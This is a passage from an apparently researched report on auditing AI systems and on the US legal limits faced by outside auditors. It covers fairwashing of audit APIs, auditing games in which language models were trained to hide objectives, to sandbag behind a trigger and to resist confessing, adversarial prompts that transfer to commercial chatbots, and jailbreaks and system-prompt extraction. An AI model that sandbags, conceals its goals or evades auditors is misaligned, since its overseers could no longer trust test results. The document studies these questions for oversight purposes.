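A successor, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), applies the test to closed models, for which the official API has to serve as the reference. It examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and combines the test with a second method that tries to identify a model from its answers. The test covered three services and eight model configurations, using mathematics, science and safety questions. One service's supposed GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models, and the identification method also suggested a mismatch.

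According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A host could pass when tested on encyclopedia text and still filter questions about suicide. The official API is also a limited reference, since a shadow service could match it perfectly and still behave differently from the ChatGPT website.

### When a platform alters its answers for auditors

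A company could also create a difference on purpose. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) considers a platform that must give a regulator an API for audits. Because the platform controls the API, it could connect the API to a fairer model than the one that serves users. Researchers call this fairwashing.

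Suppose the law requires women's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of men's, and the platform actually accepts 50% of men and 12% of women, a ratio of 0.24. If it changes 32% of women's rejections to acceptances on the audit API, women's acceptance rate there rises to about 40% and the platform passes. Further queries to the same API don't help, because they only measure the altered system more precisely. The platform can also keep its false answers consistent, so the auditor can't detect the manipulation by looking for contradictions.

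The proposed remedy is to compare the audit API with a second source, such as the public product. If every answer from one source had an exact counterpart in the other, a single mismatch would expose the platform, but the match is usually inexact. For example, a hiring company's audit API might have a field for gender while its public application form asks only for a name, so the auditor has to infer gender from the name and will sometimes be wrong.

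If the auditor's matching is right with probability $p$, an honest platform produces mismatches at a rate of $1-p$. If the platform has altered a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the rate becomes

$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

The first term covers altered answers that the auditor matched correctly, and the second covers unaltered answers that the auditor matched wrongly. The auditor accuses the platform only if it finds more mismatches than an honest platform would likely produce.

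Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this in simulations, since they had no access to a regulator's API. They trained a simple model to predict income from a public dataset and altered its answers to look fair to women. A rule that infers gender from French first names was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 checks, they report a 70% chance of detecting a platform that altered 32% of the relevant answers. Their formula as printed gives a much higher chance, because it predicts about 7 mismatches from an honest platform and 43 from a dishonest one, which would be hard to confuse.

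The method depends on the auditor seeing the real product. A platform that recognised the auditor could alter the product's answers too, much as a phone app can react to monitoring, and the two sources would then agree. The auditor must also measure the matching accuracy independently. If the platform supplied the figure, it could understate the accuracy, and the extra mismatches would be mistaken for matching errors.

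The hardest assumption to meet is that the auditor knows how far an honest platform's two sources would differ. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies at Meta. These examples show that a second source can reveal a problem, but not that either company meant to mislead. For social media data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that the API should match the public site exactly, so any discrepancy would be a sign of manipulation. An auditor who applied that rule to chatbots would conclude that Anthropic was deceiving auditors because Claude's API answered a question that its website refused. The likelier explanation is that the website has extra safeguards.

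## What can auditors learn from weights that behaviour does not show?

An auditor with access to a model's weights can search for failures directly, examine the model's internal activity and test how it behaves after more training. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need these methods, along with documents about how the developer built and deployed the system. Later experiments support this view only in part. Further training has revealed abilities that querying missed, but tools for reading internal activity have uncovered fewer hidden behaviours than the best querying methods.

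### Searching for rare failures

An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs will make it fail. If it fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ random queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure affects one input in a million, an auditor who sends 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million queries for a 95% chance. Some failures are rarer still, such as those caused by a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger.

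An auditor who has the weights can search for failures more directly by calculating a gradient. For each value in the input, the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would push the model towards failure, and how strongly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Instagram's model received, has 150,528 values, and one calculation through the network gives the gradient for all of them. Without the weights, the simplest way to get the same information is to change one value at a time and query the model after each change.

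Casper and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers used gradients to find inputs that defeated openly available language models. The same inputs then worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the researchers could only query. Such inputs often look like gibberish, so a person writing test prompts would be very unlikely to think of them. But the example also shows that an auditor can sometimes use the weights of a different model instead of those of the model being audited.

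Few users would type gibberish into a chatbot, and a product's input filter might block it. A failure triggered by gibberish is therefore better evidence of what a deliberate attacker could achieve than of what happens in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts that people wrote by hand, without using gradients.

Auditors with the weights can also alter a model's internal activity instead of its input, which makes some failures easier to find. It is reassuring if the model still works properly after these changes, but if it fails, the auditor has to work out whether any real input would produce the same activity.

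### Reading internal activity and training the model further

Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can turn up examples of this but can't rule it out. An auditor with the weights can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input, to detect whether the user seems conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if the probe fails, this is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two differently.

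A probe that finds no trace of a user's politics in a model may just have been too simple. Even when a probe does find one, the model's answer may be unaffected, since a model can represent a user's politics without changing its answer. A language model given the text "I'm a conservative" very probably represents this somewhere, so auditors will seldom get the reassuring result that a probe finds nothing. Probes are better at showing what information a model contains. Casper and colleagues cite evidence from such methods that language models represent space and time internally.

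*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes to predict whether a model is in a test or in real use. If the probes succeed, the model has the information it would need to behave well only during tests, so an auditor should put less trust in a test that found no failures. The probes' success would not be evidence that the model actually behaves differently in tests.

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability often remains, and auditors can test for it by training the model further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor who repeats this learns what the model could do if someone else retrained it, which matters if its weights are public or might leak, or if the vendor lets customers train it. The result describes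 the modified model, though, not the default behaviour of any product.

### Documents, and access without copying

Even with the weights, an auditor may be unable to tell where a problem came from. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see training data, code, internal test results and details of deployment. Audits of widely used training datasets, for example, have found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group labelled the data knows which biases to test for. Deployment details can also supply $g$ and $h$, the parts of the pipeline that a model file lacks.

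Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this:

- *Remote analysis.* With de facto white-box access, the auditor could develop analyses on a mock model before the developer's servers run them on the real one.
- *Secure rooms.* Auditors work at the developer's offices and take nothing away. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts for on-site inspections of nuclear facilities.
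- *Legal duties.* Contracts and laws bind auditors to confidentiality and independence, as they do in financial auditing.

An auditor could work out the weights from some internal values, so keeping the weights file on the server is not enough to protect them. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible is an open research problem. They also want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

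### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the trained model. They argue that only the trained model shows how the system will behave, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. This is a good reason to prefer the trained model to a description of how the developer made it. But an auditor who has the weights also has the trained model, so the argument does not favour queries over white-box access.

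They argue for queries as the minimum mainly on practical grounds. Queries reveal fewer trade secrets and cost less, and the same test works on different models even after a developer changes the architecture. An auditor can also try situations that have not yet come up in use.

The body of the 2024 paper also repeats the earlier version's guarantee that black-box results are faithful to practice. This is nearly true when auditors query the product, at least for users with the same version and settings, but less certain when they query an API. Cen and Alur themselves list ensuring that audit evidence reflects a system's deployed behaviour as an unsolved problem, which would not be necessary if the guarantee held.

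The paper's more useful contribution is a method for deciding how much evidence an audit needs. It treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor must decide whether to presume compliance or a violation. Suppose a rule allows a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The auditor tests 100 applicants from each group, and the tool selects 30 from one and 20 from the other. The gap is 10 points, but its standard error is about 6, so the true gap could easily be below 5 or well above it. This evidence is too weak to prove either compliance or a violation, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a violation.

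A company that passes an audit by default gains from giving the auditor little data, while one that fails by default has a reason to offer more. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires "statistically significant" audits but does not specify which default applies. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries to audit selection rates, provided the auditor knows what the applicants are like. They accept that queries can't show what a developer intended.

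### When averages hide unfairness

Queries can also mislead if the auditor summarises them badly. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, examine methods that work on any model because they ignore its internals. Their main example is the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's output changes on average with one characteristic. To find the effect of age, the auditor gives everyone in a dataset the same age $a$, leaves their other characteristics $x_i$ alone and averages the model's outputs:

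$$\text{PD}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a, x_i)$$

The auditor then repeats this for other ages. Suppose that going from age 30 to 50 raises men's chance of an interview from 40% to 60% and lowers women's from 60% to 40%. In a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, the average is 50% at both ages, so the plot is flat and age seems to have no effect.

Hansen and Loftus simulated a hiring system with 2,000 job seekers in which age helped one gender and hurt the other. Only 23% of one gender and 63% of the other applied, so the model's training data did not represent all job seekers. One version of the model used experience as its only input, so a plot for that version cannot show an effect of gender, even though gender had influenced how much experience people had.

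Hansen and Loftus conclude by questioning the use of any such explanation method in black-box audits. This goes too far, because an auditor can find the opposite effects of age with the same queries by plotting men and women separately, as they do themselves. The weights also would not show who had failed to apply. An auditor would need information about the applicants and the wider population to learn that, so the paper makes a better case for access to documents and data than for access to weights.

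### Experiments with planted behaviour

Researchers can compare audit methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

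The result is limited evidence for white-box access because the fourth team, which lost, lacked the training data as well as the weights. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, treats searching the training data and inspecting a model's internals as separate audit methods, and the game can't show whether the team needed the data or the weights. Only one team lacked both, so the result could also reflect that team's skill or luck.

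Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder task. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example so that a safety test underrates it. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the input contained a hidden trigger. A second group, of three or four people, had to identify those two models. The second group had the weights from the start, but for the first 160 person-hours they could only read transcripts, try prompts and use probes to detect deception. For another 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

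| Model | Truth | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors judged only Oak correctly and recommended Cedar as the one model fit to deploy. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The probes did better than the transcripts and prompts but also raised false alarms, partly because two of the models had an odd habit of using double negatives. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

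Training exposed Cedar's sandbagging: its scores rose sharply after the auditors showed it a single correct answer to a test question. Later analysis found that one example from the right test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but the auditors had run out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. Some honest models also improved with training, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. With one team and so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any of the methods works.

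Oak also shows that a small formatting change can alter a black-box result. It sandbagged when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces and performed at full ability when they were indented by two. An auditor whose test software indented the descriptions differently from the product would have measured the wrong level of ability.

The largest comparison is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a Llama model and trained the models not to confess. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

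The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. With these tools, the auditor succeeded 58.0% of the time when the target continued plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it completed an answer whose opening words it had been given. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than chat.

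Tools that used the weights did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed up the false leads.

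Some versions trained to be sceptical of AI regulation were exceptions. Using chat, the auditor found the bias in only one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into recognisable features, detected features related to regulation and criticism of government, and raised the number of successful attempts to eight. But two of the best black-box tools raised it to 15.

These results seriously undermine the view that reading a model's internals gives auditors an advantage by default. The planted behaviours should have favoured this approach, since narrow training of this kind can leave traces that are easy to read. However, the auditor often used its tools badly. For example, in two-thirds of the attempts where it could make the target continue plain text, it never did so. A better auditor might learn more from the weights.

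The results also don't show that testing the product is enough. Chatbot apps don't normally let users write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the user's next message. The ordinary chat condition is the closest to what an outside auditor can do in an app, and in that condition the auditor missed the planted behaviour almost two-thirds of the time. A vendor could close much of this gap by allowing more flexible queries, without sharing any weights.

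### The Rotterdam welfare model

Auditors rarely get a deployed model's weights with the owner's consent. One exception is the model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their audit of it in March 2023.

The reporters had sent more than 100 public records requests across Europe. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. It also supplied the list of inputs, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists, but withheld the model file for about a year, arguing that fraudsters could use it to game the system. The reporters replied that people can hardly change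 their age, the most influential input.

The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) recounts that Rotterdam agreed to hand over the model file in September 2022, days after an appeal hearing. The city had refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. At one point it offered to let the reporters test the real data on an isolated computer in its basement, much like the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues propose, but it backed out. The reporters got the data by accident when Rotterdam sent them charts whose underlying code contained the records, without names or addresses. The city later asked them to delete the records.

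The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, to turn 315 inputs into a risk score between 0 and 1. The questions and the values at the ends of the branches are its equivalent of weights. To isolate the effect of one input, the reporters made copies of the training data, changed that input for everyone, and compared the scores. Lighthouse Reports counted a person as high risk if their score was above the cut-off for the top 10% of the training data.

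When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model rated 2.22 times as many people high risk as when everyone had good Dutch. It rated 1.25 times as many people high risk when everyone was a woman as when everyone was a man. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data, but changing only whether people had children raised the number rated high risk by a factor of 1.09. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from other characteristics that parents tended to have.

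The reporters got these results by feeding in records and reading the scores, although they described their audit as taking the model apart from the inside. They could have got the same results through an interface if the city had offered one. The file let them run unlimited queries on any combination of inputs, and the other materials showed them which queries to run.

Those materials also revealed problems that the model file alone would not have. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of WIRED's article, the system turned any caseworker comment about a recipient into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city's code contained a bias test that the city said it never ran, although it did run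 similar tests and found that the model flagged some groups too often.

The reporters could not establish whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city refused to tell them which people in the data had broken the rules. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients, so the reporters' cut-off was probably too high. With that cut-off, the model rated just over 26% of migrant mothers, a group the reporters constructed, as high risk, compared with nearly 50% with an estimate of the real cut-off.

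Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and the reporters also had only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its inputs were the same as in 2017 and 2018, which makes similar biases in earlier versions plausible but doesn't show how large they were.

Above all, the file held no record of what officials did with the scores. Rotterdam also chose people for investigation at random and through themed checks, and people under investigation couldn't tell which method had picked them. The reporters asked recipients to request their own scores from the city under data protection law, and spent weeks in mothers' groups to find people willing to talk. One mother described investigators going through her laundry and counting toothbrushes, and an official review later upheld her complaint. No test of the model could show whether investigators treated people with high scores more harshly than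 people picked at random. Nor could it show how caseworkers would have written their notes if they had known the model used them, which their manual did not mention.

Even this much access is unusual. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes American agencies that refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. The non-profit Electronic Privacy Information Center had spent several years requesting records about Fraudcaster, a commercial system for detecting benefits fraud, and still did not have a full list of Fraudcaster's inputs.

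## What does US law allow an outside auditor to take apart?

No single US statute covers audits of machine-learning systems. Copyright law covers copying a model, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) covers bypassing the technical measures that protect it, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers accessing someone else's computer without authorization. Contract law covers the terms the auditor accepted when installing the app, and trade-secret law covers how the auditor obtained the vendor's confidential information. An auditor can comply with four of these and still be liable under the fifth. Courts made most of the relevant rules in disputes over video games, garage-door openers and police databases, so applying them to model weights takes some guesswork.

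| Route | Laws most likely to matter |
|---|---|
| The product as used | Contract |
| The instrumented product | Contract, copyright if the auditor decompiles the app, and section 1201 if the auditor defeats a lock |
| The vendor's API | Contract, and the CFAA if the vendor has banned the auditor |
| A copied model file | Copyright, contract, trade secrets, and section 1201 if the file is encrypted |
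| A reconstruction from outputs | Contract and trade secrets |
| Weights handed over by the owner | The agreement with the owner |

### Copying software to study it

Decompiling an app, as West and colleagues did with TikTok and Instagram, makes a copy of the program. Copyright owners normally control copying, but US law allows fair use. Courts judge whether a use is fair by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market.

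The leading case is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a games company, disassembled the code in Sega's game cartridges to learn what a cartridge needed to run on Sega's console, and then wrote its own games. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that the copying this involved was fair use. Its rule applies when disassembly is the only way to reach a program's ideas and functions, which copyright does not protect, and the person copying has a legitimate reason to want them. The same court reached a similar result in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000).

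These decisions bind federal courts in California and other western states. Wisconsin, where West and colleagues worked, is in another circuit, whose courts can choose whether to follow *Sega*.

An auditor's purpose looks better than Accolade's, because the auditor won't sell a competing product. The harder condition to meet is that copying must be the only way to get the information. If the auditor wants error rates, the vendor can answer that the auditor could have measured them by putting photographs in front of the camera. The argument for copying is stronger if the auditor wants to train a probe on the model's internal activity, because testing through the camera doesn't give access to that activity.

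US law also hasn't settled whether copyright protects weights at all. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, wrote in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the copyrightability of generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined". Copyright requires a human author, but an algorithm sets the values of the weights. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, which might be enough to meet the requirement. If copyright doesn't protect weights, copying them doesn't infringe copyright, although the code that ships with them would still be protected.

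West and colleagues hold that taking or reconstructing weights infringes the vendor's intellectual property. That view is therefore too confident as a description of US copyright law, especially for reconstruction, where the auditor never copies the vendor's file.

### Breaking a digital lock

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, six years after *Sega*. Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a digital lock that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, unless an exception applies. Bypassing the lock is itself the violation, whatever the person does afterwards.

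Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door remotes. The Ninth Circuit did not require one in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. An auditor in California could therefore have a good fair-use argument for studying a file and still be liable for unlocking it. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the vendor proves no loss. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

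The cryptographer Matthew Green challenged section 1201 as a restriction on speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected his claim that the provision is invalid on its face, but a researcher could still challenge how it is applied in their own case.

The statute has permanent exceptions. The Federal Register (2021) lists several that sound useful to auditors, but none fits an audit of bias well:

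- *Interoperability.* This covers certain reverse engineering to make programs work together, which was Accolade's purpose and isn't an auditor's.
- *Encryption research.* This covers research into the encryption, so it would help someone who studies the lock more than someone who wants what is behind it.
- *Security testing.* An auditor can authorise tests on a phone they own, but the tests must concern security flaws.
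- *Personal information.* The exception applies to acts "solely for the purpose of preventing" its collection or spread. Someone might invoke it to stop an app from analysing faces. Measuring whether the analysis is worse for some groups doesn't prevent anything.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the Register's recommendation. One covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed, and must design the tests to avoid harm. Another exemption lets owners unlock a smartphone's operating system to install software it would otherwise refuse. This may help an auditor who needs full control of a phone to attach monitoring tools, but it covers only the phone's locks, not those inside an app.

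Section 1201 also bans trafficking in circumvention tools, and the Librarian of Congress can't lift that ban. An auditor with an exemption may therefore be allowed to decrypt a file but not to give the decryption software to other researchers so they can check the result.

### The 2024 request for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption to get past access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Weiss filed little more than the petition, and supporters made most of the argument: HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws; the Hacking Policy Council, which promotes legal protection for security research; OpenPolicy; and a group of academic researchers.

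They broadened the request to cover "AI trustworthiness" research, including research on discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. The existing security exemption might not cover such work, because a chatbot can discriminate without having a security flaw.

The opponents were ACT (a trade association for app developers), the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group of copyright owners. ACT warned of damage to "all software markets". The disc licensors feared that the exemption would reach televisions and disc players with AI components. All of them thought the request was too broad. Their narrower objection, which turned out to matter more, was that the supporters had not identified a lock that section 1201 protected. They thought the platforms' terms of use were stopping the researchers.

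The Justice Department's computer crime section sided with the researchers in an April 2024 letter, which recognised that the security exemption "may not be sufficiently broad in its current form" for research outside security. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum from the Hacking Policy Council to the Copyright Office, describes the letter as unequivocal support for the Council's proposal. The passages it quotes say that good-faith research on harmful outputs should have an exemption, but they recommend that the Office consider clarifying or amending the existing exemptions and do not quite endorse the Council's wording. Senator Mark Warner also asked the Office to consider extending the security exemption to safety flaws, including bias.

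In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the request. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. Even if a vendor could make a case for infringement, she thought all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers. But she concluded that the platforms restricted the research through their terms of service and by closing accounts under those terms, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not prevent them from doing either.

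She reached this conclusion by comparing each barrier with the statute's definitions. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in ordinary operation, it requires a user to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Circumventing it means descrambling, decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it.

A password system is clearly an access control, but most district courts have held that entering a valid password doesn't circumvent it, even without permission to use that password. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban gives the platform valid credentials, so the Register thought section 1201 did not apply. She added that she was not approving the conduct.

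Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, did not meet the definition of an access control because the user only has to wait, without supplying anything. Supporters had described programs that pause for longer after each refusal as a form of circumvention, but the Register pointed out that OpenAI recommends such pauses in its own documentation.

Chatbots refuse some requests because of guardrails such as filters, hidden instructions and safety training. The Register of Copyrights found that these guardrails don't control access, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. A "jailbreak" prompt, which gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, is processed like any other. The Register took a similar view of fine-tuning that undoes safety training, partly because harmless fine-tuning sometimes undoes it by accident.

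The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register of Copyrights must consult, agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits. It disagreed about prompts that make a model reveal its hidden instructions, which it considered circumvention because the model is trained to keep them secret. This case is harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the hidden instructions may be a copyrighted text that users can't normally see, whereas a forbidden answer doesn't exist until the model writes it. But the Register's reading fits the definition better, because there is no key or other information that an authorised user would supply to read the instructions.

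The evidence of harm to research was thin. One study had left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. The image service Midjourney had banned an artist, Reid Southen, who was showing that it reproduced copyrighted pictures. Southen opened two more accounts, finished the project and lost those accounts too. Neither case showed any sign that section 1201 had deterred anyone.

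The supporters also submitted an open letter about researchers' fear of legal risk, signed by more than 350 people. The Hacking Policy Council argued that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof in earlier cycles. The Register agreed that such proof isn't always necessary. But she doubted that vendors had a valid claim under section 1201, so she wanted at least one example of research abandoned because of that section.

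The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on the Register of Copyrights' recommendation, effective 28 October. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought testers of AI systems had "cause to celebrate", because the Copyright Office's reasoning now weighs against a vendor that threatens them under section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt. A court would probably take that reasoning seriously but doesn't have to follow it.

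### Encrypted models on a user's device

The 2024 findings concern hosted platforms, where the model runs on the vendor's servers. The Register noted that the proposal could also cover phones, televisions and operating systems, but that the supporters' comments and the research they cited didn't discuss any of these. She therefore narrowed the proposed class to match the evidence before analysing the class.

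The supporters' proposed text applied to research on "a lawfully acquired device", or on a system whose owner or operator had given permission. Researchers who test a chatbot against its vendor's wishes have neither such a device nor permission, so the text would not have helped the researchers described in the evidence. It would have helped someone auditing a model on their own phone. The evidence included no one doing this, although Sun and colleagues had published their study of protected models in Android apps in 2020.

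NTIA proposed dropping the condition about devices and permission. The Register would have had "significant reservations" about that, because researchers would be using other people's servers without the right to do so, and the vendors would be paying for the computation.

Her reasoning about prompts doesn't carry over to an encrypted model file. The statute's definition of circumvention expressly includes "to decrypt an encrypted work", and a decryption key is information that a user must apply to gain access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concludes that section 1201 likely still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's article, had represented the Hacking Policy Council before the Copyright Office, so he was conceding this despite wanting the opposite result.

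An auditor could still argue that, if copyright doesn't protect weights, a lock that guards only weights doesn't control access to a copyrighted work. That argument is weaker if the encrypted package also contains code. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer cartridges, the Sixth Circuit held that a lock did not control access to a program that the printer's owner could read without passing it. An auditor might compare that program to a model that the app leaves readable elsewhere on the phone. But a vendor could answer that the model is readable there only because the app has just applied the key. Neither argument has a firm precedent for models.

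The security exemption is a better defence if the audit is about security. It should cover a search for a backdoor in a model on the auditor's own phone, assuming the weights count as part of a computer program. An audit of whether age estimates are worse for Black children is much less likely to qualify. NTIA suggested that biased outputs might count as a "security flaw or vulnerability", but the Register declined to adopt that reading. Expanding an existing exemption requires a petition to expand it, and Weiss and the supporters had petitioned for a new one. The Register also thought the two exemptions covered distinct uses. The word "solely" in the security exemption also makes it risky to decrypt a file for a security test and then use the file to measure bias.

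Many audits don't require circumvention. Many of the Android apps that Sun and colleagues examined left their models unprotected, so there was nothing to circumvent. Burgess and colleagues could download the public models that Examplify used. West and colleagues let TikTok and Instagram run their own models and recorded the results, which involves less risk under section 1201 than decrypting a file. If a vendor adds checks that stop the app when they detect monitoring, defeating them might count as deactivating a technological measure, depending on whether the checks control access to the code or only prevent it from running.

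### The 2027 cycle

The temporary exemptions expire in October 2027, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) began the process of replacing them on 9 June 2026. Blaze and Bellovin asked to keep the exemption for security research in one of the renewal petitions, *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), opponents of that exemption had raised enough doubt that it must go through the full process again. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter's account of the notice, confirms that the security exemption is due for renewal. A renewal can't change an exemption's wording,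 so the uncertainty about bias research would continue until October 2030.

The Office grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Gayed names six of them, one each on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions and repair, and two on video games. None of the six is about AI research, but Gayed does not name the other four.

The notice does mention AI when discussing an exemption that lets researchers at non-profit universities unlock books and films for text and data mining. Replying to publishers' concerns, the Office said the exemption permits researchers to get past locks to compile training data for AI models. The part on written works excludes computer programs, so a researcher may be able to unlock novels to train a model but can't rely on the same exemption to unlock a vendor's model.

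Petitions for new exemptions closed on 24 August 2026. Supporters of the ten classes have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, a comment can't add one. The next cycle's exemptions would not take effect until October 2030, though Congress could act sooner.

A future petition would need the evidence that was missing in 2024, such as an example of an auditor who left an encrypted model alone because of section 1201. The TikTok and Instagram study is close to such an example, but according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's account, the researchers left the models alone because of the apps' terms of service. The Register could respond, as she did about chatbots, that an exemption wouldn't remove that obstacle.

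### Access to someone else's computer

The CFAA, the main federal law against hacking, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. For years, auditors worried that breaking a website's terms of service might violate the law.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington, DC, whether they could create fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. The judge concluded that violating a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and dismissed the case because the planned research was not a crime. A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court soon also interpreted the CFAA narrowly.

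*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the test is whether a person may enter a particular part of a computer, not why they do so. The Court described this as asking whether the gates are "up or down", but it did not decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

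An auditor who sends a chatbot unwelcome questions from an ordinary account is therefore in a fairly strong position under the CFAA, but a banned auditor who opens a new account is in a weaker one. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the CFAA when it received a letter telling it to stop collecting data from Facebook but continued, and got around a block on its IP address. The Register's view that opening a new account doesn't violate section 1201 is no defence under the CFAA.

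The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy takes its definition of such research from the DMCA exemption, so it has the same gap for research on bias. It also discourages charges for merely breaking terms of service. One example it gives is creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites, which would cover the plan in *Sandvig*. Companies can still bring civil suits, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the department has been exploring protection for people who disclose flaws in AI systems.

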